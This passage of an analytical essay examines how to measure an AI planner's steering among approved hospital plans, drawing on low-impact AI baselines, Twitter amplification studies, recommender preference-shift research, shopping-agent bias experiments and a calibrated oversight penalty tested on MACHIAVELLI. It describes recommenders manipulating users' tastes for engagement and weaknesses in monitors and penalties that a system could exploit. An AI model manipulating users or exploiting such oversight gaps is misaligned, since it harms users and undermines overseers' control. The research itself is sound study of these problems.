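Their method needs a measure of how similar two answers are. They suggest the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts. For example, an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym would be a near-copy. This test is reasonable for chatbot answers but risky for hospital plans. Two long plans might differ only in the vendor's name, and the measure could treat them as copies even though the managers want to compare the vendors.

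### If nobody switches the AI on

Impact penalties have a partial counterpart to this problem. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses as its baseline a world in which the AI never starts. In its thought experiment, that world is possible because the AI's start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI should then leave the world much as it would be if the gas had blocked the signal.

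The AI doesn't set this baseline, but the designers don't fully control it either, because it depends on what people do when the AI fails to start. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that people would probably try again. The "never switched on" world would then soon contain the AI and whatever it does.

A hospital that used this baseline could end up comparing the planner with itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the managers would restart a planner that failed, and a 10% chance that they would let the staff choose. The restarted planner always picks A, and the staff pick A half the time, so A has a 95% chance in the reference. The planner's pick would show only 0.07 bits of steering. The managers could specify that nobody restarts the planner, but then they would be inventing part of the baseline instead of predicting it.

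Armstrong and Levinstein also consider having a substitute send a message if the AI doesn't start, so that a message no longer proves that the AI is running. The substitute could be a person, a weaker AI, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. In one version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If it doesn't start, a random draw picks the stock instead, with a 1/1,000 chance of picking the one that does best.

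That figure is exact because someone else supplied the list. An AI that always found the best stock would have been a thousand times as likely to pick it as a random draw, which is 9.97 bits. If the AI had first cut the list to ten stocks that included the best one, a random draw from those ten would have had a 1/10 chance of picking it, and the AI's choice from the shorter list would have counted for only 3.32 bits.

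### Plans from another source

The managers could do something similar by getting the reference plans from another source, for example a consultancy that receives the same request but never sees the planner's list. The same reviewers would then judge the consultancy's plans. Suppose 40 of those plans pass, and four of them use A. A's chance in the reference is then 10%, and a planner that always picks A shows 3.32 bits.

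This total stays the same whatever the planner puts on its own list. With the original list, writing the list raised A's chance from 10% to 25%, which is 1.32 bits, and picking from it raised the chance from 25% to 100%, which is 2 bits. With the ten variants, writing accounts for 2.32 bits and picking for 1. With only A's plans on the list, writing accounts for all 3.32. Comparing the planner's pick with its own list measures only the picking part, so the managers would learn more from both comparisons.

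The outside plans cost money, though, and 40 of them give only a rough estimate. Four out of 40 is consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 23%, so the planner's total could be between 2.1 and 4.7 bits. The consultancy may also share the planner's habits, as a weaker model might.

Original ideas are also a problem, because the reference assigns zero probability to any plan the consultancy would never have thought of. Suppose sharing surgeons between hospitals is such a plan. If the planner suggests it, the planner's relative entropy from the reference is infinite, however good the idea is. Managers who use a planner to find plans that people would miss would see its best work recorded as extreme steering.

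### Settling the reference in advance

Another reply is to fix the reference before anyone knows the task, as the designer of an impact penalty fixes the no-op. The managers might keep a register of 50 software companies and always use an even draw from it as the reference. The planner's list and the result then can't affect the reference.

But a register drawn up without a task in mind will fit most tasks badly. If only eight of the 50 companies make booking systems, a pick of A shows log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. Of these, 2.64 bits come from avoiding companies that couldn't have done the job, which any competent planner would do. Removing the other 42 companies lowers the figure to 3 bits, but someone has to do this after the task is known, and deciding which companies could do the job is partly a matter of judgement. The register would also be useless for a project where the important choice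 is a building or a drug.

The managers could fix a procedure instead of a list. They might commit in January to asking the same consultancy for 40 plans whenever they give the planner a task. The plans would then suit each task, and nobody could change the source to suit the result. But the managers would face all the drawbacks of outside plans every time. If the consultancy's knowledge of the market went out of date, they would have to keep using the consultancy or break the commitment.

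### Grouping by what people care about

Grouping plans by their outcomes takes less work, because the managers can use the planner's own list. It also makes copies harmless, as long as they fall into the same group as the originals. But if the list contains no plans from B, the managers have to get one from somewhere else to give B an equal chance.

The managers also have to choose how to group the plans. Suppose each of their three hospitals either uses A or doesn't, which makes eight combinations. If each combination is equally likely, all three hospitals use A with a chance of 1/8, and a planner that always chooses that combination scores 3 bits. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred a different weighting. Here it would give equal chances to the four possible totals (none, one, two or three hospitals using A), then divide each chance equally among the combinations with that total. The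 chance that all three use A would then be 1/4, and the same planner would score 2 bits. Carnap's reason was that a difference in labels alone shouldn't count. But if one of the three is a children's hospital, the managers may care which hospitals use A as well as how many do.

Describing plans in more detail doesn't remove the choice of how to group them. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that a powerful AI would find it hard to change anything important without disturbing some of them. If managers grouped plans using enough of these facts, every plan would differ from every other and get its own group, so they would be back to counting each plan separately.

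A purely physical description can also give the wrong things priority. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that notices it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which would noticeably change the orbits of the planets over a billion years. A measure based on the mass moved would treat killing everyone on Earth as trivial by comparison. They conclude that measuring impact requires specifying what matters to people. Choosing to group plans by vendor instead of by start date requires this too.

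Even managers who agree on what matters may not be able to treat all of it evenly at once. Suppose all of A's plans use a new site and all of B's and C's use the main hospital. If each company has a 1/3 chance of being drawn, the new site has only a 1/3 chance. If each site has a 1/2 chance, so does A, and no single draw is even over both companies and sites. The encyclopedia makes the general point that any assignment of probabilities can respect some symmetries but not all of them. The managers could use one reference for companies and another for sites, but they would still have to decide which other outcomes should have their own reference.

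## What happened where choices among acceptable options were measured?

No published study appears to have measured how an AI planner chooses among approved plans. But researchers have measured simpler choices, such as which tweets a feed shows first or which of eight fitness watches a shopping agent buys. These researchers also needed a reference choice, and some of the faults described so far appeared in their results.

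### Tweets in order of time

Twitter (now X) began ranking its main feed with machine learning in 2016. It left a random 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed tweets from accounts they follow, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed, using the chronological feed as their reference choice.

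Their measure, the amplification ratio, is how much more likely users of the ranked feed are to see a set of tweets than users of the chronological feed. A ratio of 0% means both groups are equally likely to see the tweets, and 100% means users of the ranked feed are twice as likely. In the hospital, where an even draw picks vendor A 25% of the time, a planner that always picks A has an amplification ratio of 300%.

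The researchers looked at tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the United Kingdom the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant.

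The result depended on how the researchers grouped the tweets. When they calculated a separate ratio for each politician, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the chronological feed shows both politicians in a party to the same 100 people. Ranking then doubles every politician's audience to 200. In one party, both politicians reach the same 200 people, so the party's reach doubles. In the other, the two politicians' audiences no longer overlap, so the party's reach quadruples to 400, although none of the four politicians gained more than the others.

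The findings for news articles also depended on which list the researchers used to label outlets as left or right. As with the hospital's vendors and sites, someone had to decide which groups to compare.

The ranking algorithm also affected the reference group, whose members saw tweets that other people had shared after finding them in a ranked feed. Huszár and colleagues expect this made their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment influenced the algorithm it was measuring.

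### What earlier rankings leave behind

In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich call this the best measurement of amplification on a real platform so far, but they dispute that a chronological feed is neutral. The feed contains tweets from accounts the user chose to follow, and the platform influenced that choice through its search results, follow suggestions and past rankings.

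Lum and Lazovich demonstrated the problem with a simulation of 100 accounts. In each round, every account posts a random number, and the algorithm shows each user the posts closest to the user's own number. It also gives a few favoured accounts a boost unrelated to relevance. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they are shown. After 50 rounds, they divided how often the favoured accounts appeared in the algorithm's feed by how often those accounts appeared in a chronological feed.

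When the algorithm was fair for the first 50 rounds and then gave some accounts a large boost, those accounts appeared about four times as often in its feed as in the chronological feed. When it gave the same boost from the start, the measured amplification was zero, however large the boost, because users had come to follow so many favoured accounts that the chronological feed was equally biased. When the researchers reduced a boost that had been large, the favoured accounts even appeared to be at a disadvantage.

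This is the fault of the stepwise inaction baseline, and the hospital's readings fell from 2 to 0.32 bits for the same reason. The simulation is very simple, since its users follow accounts at random, but an experiment on real users had results in the same direction.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among participants who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities than those who didn't switch, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Among participants who had previously used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

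Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed. A researcher who had only switched the algorithm off might have concluded that it had no political effect. But the two groups had chosen their original feeds, so they may also have differed in how easily their opinions changed.

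Lum and Lazovich's objection applies less to the control group that Huszár and colleagues used, because its members had never had a ranked feed. It still applies in part, because those members used Twitter's search and its suggestions of whom to follow.

A chronological feed also has its own leanings. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), another experiment on Twitter, news made up 3.26% of the tweets in the chronological feed and 0.94% of those in the ranked one, and the news in the chronological feed came from more extreme sources. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) also found that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological feed, and noted that this feed is vulnerable to a kind of spam that doesn't affect the ranked one. An account that posts more often takes up more of a chronological feed, much as adding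 ten variants of vendor A's plans makes an even draw more likely to pick vendor A.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, conclude that no baseline is neutral for every purpose. They list a chronological feed, a random selection and an earlier version of the same algorithm as candidates, and recommend comparing several. They also ask researchers to state the period a measurement covers, because users can take three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) still uses a chronological feed as a reference. It compares the chronological feed on X with the algorithmic one, using accounts that browse both, and warns that what an account does in one feed may affect what it sees in the other.

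Lum and Lazovich would rather do without a baseline. For harmful content, they suggest counting how many people see it. For fairness, they suggest measuring how unequally a platform distributes attention, alongside how satisfied its users are. The hospital's managers could likewise report only that vendor A holds all four contracts. They would avoid arguments about the baseline, but they would no longer know how much of A's success came from the planner. A measure of inequality also has a zero point, usually equal shares, which reintroduces the even draw as a baseline.

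### Tastes that would have changed anyway

A recommender system, software that picks items to show a user, can change what people like as well as what they see. It may get more clicks by making the user's tastes easier to satisfy. To measure this effect, researchers need to know how those tastes would have developed without the system.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) took the idea directly from the work on side effects, and wrote that their reference plays the role of the baseline in that work. Their two references were the user's initial preferences, which correspond to the starting-state baseline, and how preferences would shift if the recommender showed items at random. They would have liked to know how people's tastes would develop if they could see all existing content, but nobody can collect such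 data.

They tested both in a simulation, because real preferences can't be observed directly. They scored each recommender on how engaging its selections would be under three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had under random recommendations. An ordinary long-term recommender maximizes only the first score, while their penalized version maximizes the sum of all three.

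| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it did so by shifting users' tastes far from both references. Training for the short term reduced this shift but didn't eliminate it. The penalized recommender got somewhat less engagement and kept users' tastes much closer to both references. It was bound to do well on scores it was trained to maximize, and Carroll and colleagues had set up the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement. The experiment therefore shows that such a penalty can work, but not how often real recommenders manipulate people.

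Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that only tried to match people's initial preferences would try to keep those preferences from changing. This is interference, the fault that led the gridworld agent to take the sushi off the belt. Their own results may show a trace of it, since the penalized recommender's selections suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their preferences at the time (5.28).

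Such a result is possible because the measure subtracts one engagement score from another, so the "distance" from the initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. The argument that the hospital's planner could never do better than plan 8 relied on distances that can't fall below zero. If the measure can go negative, a system may gain by overshooting its reference.

The random recommender also influenced users. Users in the simulation adapted their tastes to the content they expected to see, and random items shifted those tastes in the opposite direction to the trained recommenders. Selecting at random with equal odds takes the choice away from the system, but people still react to what is selected.

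### Eight products and no requirements

Shopping agents are a closer match to choosing among approved plans, because they choose from a short list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements, so any of the eight was acceptable.

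With the products in random positions, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Claude's choices raised the watch's share by 32.5 points compared with an even draw, which would pick it 12.5% of the time, and by about 20 points compared with either of the other models. Neither difference proves a bias, because the watch may have been a good one.

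To separate bias from judgement, the researchers varied one thing at a time at random. They shuffled the positions, attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products, and made small random changes to prices and ratings. Then they fitted a model in which each product has a utility U, and the agent buys product j with probability

exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

For Claude, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to a product's utility, which multiplies its odds by e^1.06, or 2.89. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The label makes them 2.89 to 9, which is a chance of 24.3%. The table shows what each change does to a product that starts at 10%:

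| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

This design largely avoids the problem of the reference choice. It compares the same agent's choices with and without the label, so nobody has to say which watch an unsteered agent would buy. But it works only for features that someone thinks to vary, and the hospital's reviewers didn't think of the vendor.

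Position mattered about as much as the labels. Claude bought a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The researchers' estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, Claude's choices would differ from an even draw by 0.28 in total variation, or 0.30 bits. An even draw is a fair reference here because nothing about identical products could justify a preference.

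Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. Anyone who had used the preview as a reference for the official release would have measured the biases of both.

Allouah and colleagues did not compare the agents with human shoppers, but they expressed some effects as prices, which are easier to interpret than bits. With Claude as the agent, a seller whose product gets the "Overall Pick" label could charge 92% more without losing sales. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) develops this method further and cautions that a high figure may mean only that the agent gives little attention to price. The paper also found a strong bias towards the first items on a list.

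*BiasBusters* (2025) gave language models sets of software tools that do the same job, and measured the total variation between the models' choices and an even draw, which served as the reference. The choices were far from even. Rewording the instructions changed which tools the models favoured but did not remove the bias.

A preference that usually has little effect can still decide the choice when options are equal. In the 14,395 trials of *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in how language models ranked products, and brand explained 1.2%. But brand mattered when products were identical, and it had its largest effect on products of medium quality. Reviewing plans makes such ties more likely, because it removes the plans that are clearly worse.

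### Meeting the same requirements

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the study most like a choice among approved plans. The researchers gave 12 language-model agents 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers, and let the agents search the web. Another language model checked which of the customer's requirements each result met, without seeing which site it came from. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, much as the hospital's managers might compare plans that passed the same checklist.

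The researchers removed the effect of position by showing each list in every rotation. A list of ten results appears ten times, with each result in each place once. They used these comparisons to calculate a score for every site. A score of +10 means that the agent picks the site's results 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

All 12 agents preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas. For the most common sites, the typical score was +15 for a preferred site and −18 for an avoided one. The preference could also outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent picked only one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and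 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

Results that meet the same requirements can still differ in ways the requirements leave out, so the agents might have had good reasons for their preference. Song and colleagues therefore hid the site names, which weakened the preference. They also swapped the names without changing the content, and every agent picked the same result more often when it carried the name of a preferred site.

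The agents mostly agreed, which is a reason not to use a weaker planner as the reference. All 12 preferred Walmart, with scores from +11 to +25. Two Qwen models scored +20 and +21, so using either as the reference for the other would have nearly erased the measured preference for Walmart.

The average site is also an imperfect reference because, like an even draw, it depends on which sites the search returned. When an agent likes some sites more than others, some must fall below the average, even if the agent likes them all. A negative score therefore means that a site scored below the average for this list.

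Song and colleagues also showed how a preference like this can arise without anyone intending it. When they trained a model on examples in which one site more often had the better result, the model learned to prefer the site itself. The hospital's planner could learn to favour vendor A in the same way if A's plans happened to be better during the planner's training.

### Running the same test on plans

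The hospital's managers could copy this method by swapping the vendors' names throughout the 20 plans, shuffling the order and asking the planner to choose a few hundred times without carrying anything out. If it chose plan 7 in 80% of trials under vendor A's name and 30% under a competitor's, the name would account for 50 percentage points. The managers could measure this without first deciding what an unsteered choice would be.

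However, a plan is harder to relabel than a hotel. The shopping agents saw a price, a rating and a short description, which stay plausible under another name. A hospital plan might depend on A's data format, prices and nearest engineers. Some of those details would be false under a competitor's name, and the planner might reject the plan for that reason. The managers could change the details too, but then they would be comparing two different plans.

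Separating the effects of different features is also easier in the shopping studies. Allouah and colleagues had nearly 4,000 lists for each model, so they could estimate the effects of many features at once. The managers have 20 long plans that differ in hundreds of ways, so even with thousands of repeated choices they can't separate the effect of the vendor from the effects of the other features that go with it. They would need more plans, or plans in which they had varied the important features themselves.

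These agents chose from options someone else had written, though one experiment came close to the planner's double role. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. This raised the product's share by 2.7 to 5.6 points on average, depending on the shopping agent, although most rewrites had no clear effect. A planner describes every plan on its list, so if the managers use a weaker model as the reference, the planner's wording could influence that model's pick too.

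None of the shopping agents lost reward for departing from a baseline. Their choices can show a preference for some options, but not whether a penalty for steering would make an agent interfere with other events or offset its own effects.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati tested a penalty of that kind, the one that compares overseers' ratings of each action with their ratings of a baseline action. They call the method, which builds on attainable utility, Calibrated Collective Oversight. If q_i is an overseer's rating, s the situation, a the candidate action and a₀ the baseline action, the penalty is

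Δ(s,a) = Σ_i |q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀)|

The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score, Δ is the penalty, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose one action has a U of 8 and a penalty of 6, and the baseline action has a U of 5 and no penalty. The system takes the first action if λ is below 0.5 and the baseline action if λ is above 0.5.

Designers of impact penalties had no good way to choose this weight. Overman and Bayati adjust it after every action:

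λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

The loss measures how much harm the action did, from 0 to 1. The rate of harm users will accept is α, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With both α and η at 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. It therefore takes nine harmless actions to offset one harmful one, so λ settles where about one action in ten does harm.

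They suggest three options for the baseline action: the action with the least harm by some known measure, the one on which the overseers' ratings vary least, or doing nothing. In the hospital, doing nothing would let the waiting lists grow. Choosing the plan the overseers most agree on is no safer when they all miss the same fault, as they would with the software that drops allergy warnings.

The choice matters because the guarantee assumes that the baseline action never does harm. Let λ̄ be the weight above which the system always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati proved that after t + 1 actions, the average loss is at most

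α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight. If λ̄ is 0.6, λ₀ is 0 and α and η are both 0.1, the limit after 100 actions is 0.1 + 7/100, or 17%. After 1,000 actions it is 10.7%. The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if someone chooses them to cause trouble.

They tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about five possible actions in each scene. Five overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. These are the averages for ten runs of 100 steps in one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*:

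| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets. At α = 0.15, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty. Overman and Bayati say this setting halved the violations, but the reduction in their figures is 41%.

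The baseline's perfect score is weak evidence of its safety. The loss counts only the violations beyond those of the least bad action in the scene, so the baseline action scores zero by definition. If every action in a scene harms someone, the least harmful one still counts as harmless. Likewise, if every plan in an approved set dropped the allergy warnings, the least harmful plan would still count as harmless.

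Comparing actions scene by scene also has the weakness of the stepwise inaction baseline. If an earlier choice leads to a scene with only bad options, the harm in that scene no longer counts. The experiment did not test for this.

Adjusting λ also doesn't help when the overseers give two plans the same ratings, as with the factory plans that differed only in the supplier's share. The proof avoids this case by requiring every action other than the baseline to have a penalty above zero. If the plan with the faulty software gets the same ratings as the baseline plan and the planner scores it higher, the system will keep picking it. Each time the faulty plan does harm, λ goes up, but this only rules out more of the other plans.

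The method also needs many choices to learn from. Overman and Bayati say that it controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The hospital awards only four contracts. With the numbers above, the limit after four choices is 185%, which rules nothing out. The managers could start λ at 0.7 instead of 0, which would lower the limit to 10% from the first choice onward. But λ would then stay above 0.6 for all four contracts, so the system would take the baseline plan every time, and the hospital would be exactly as safe as under that plan.
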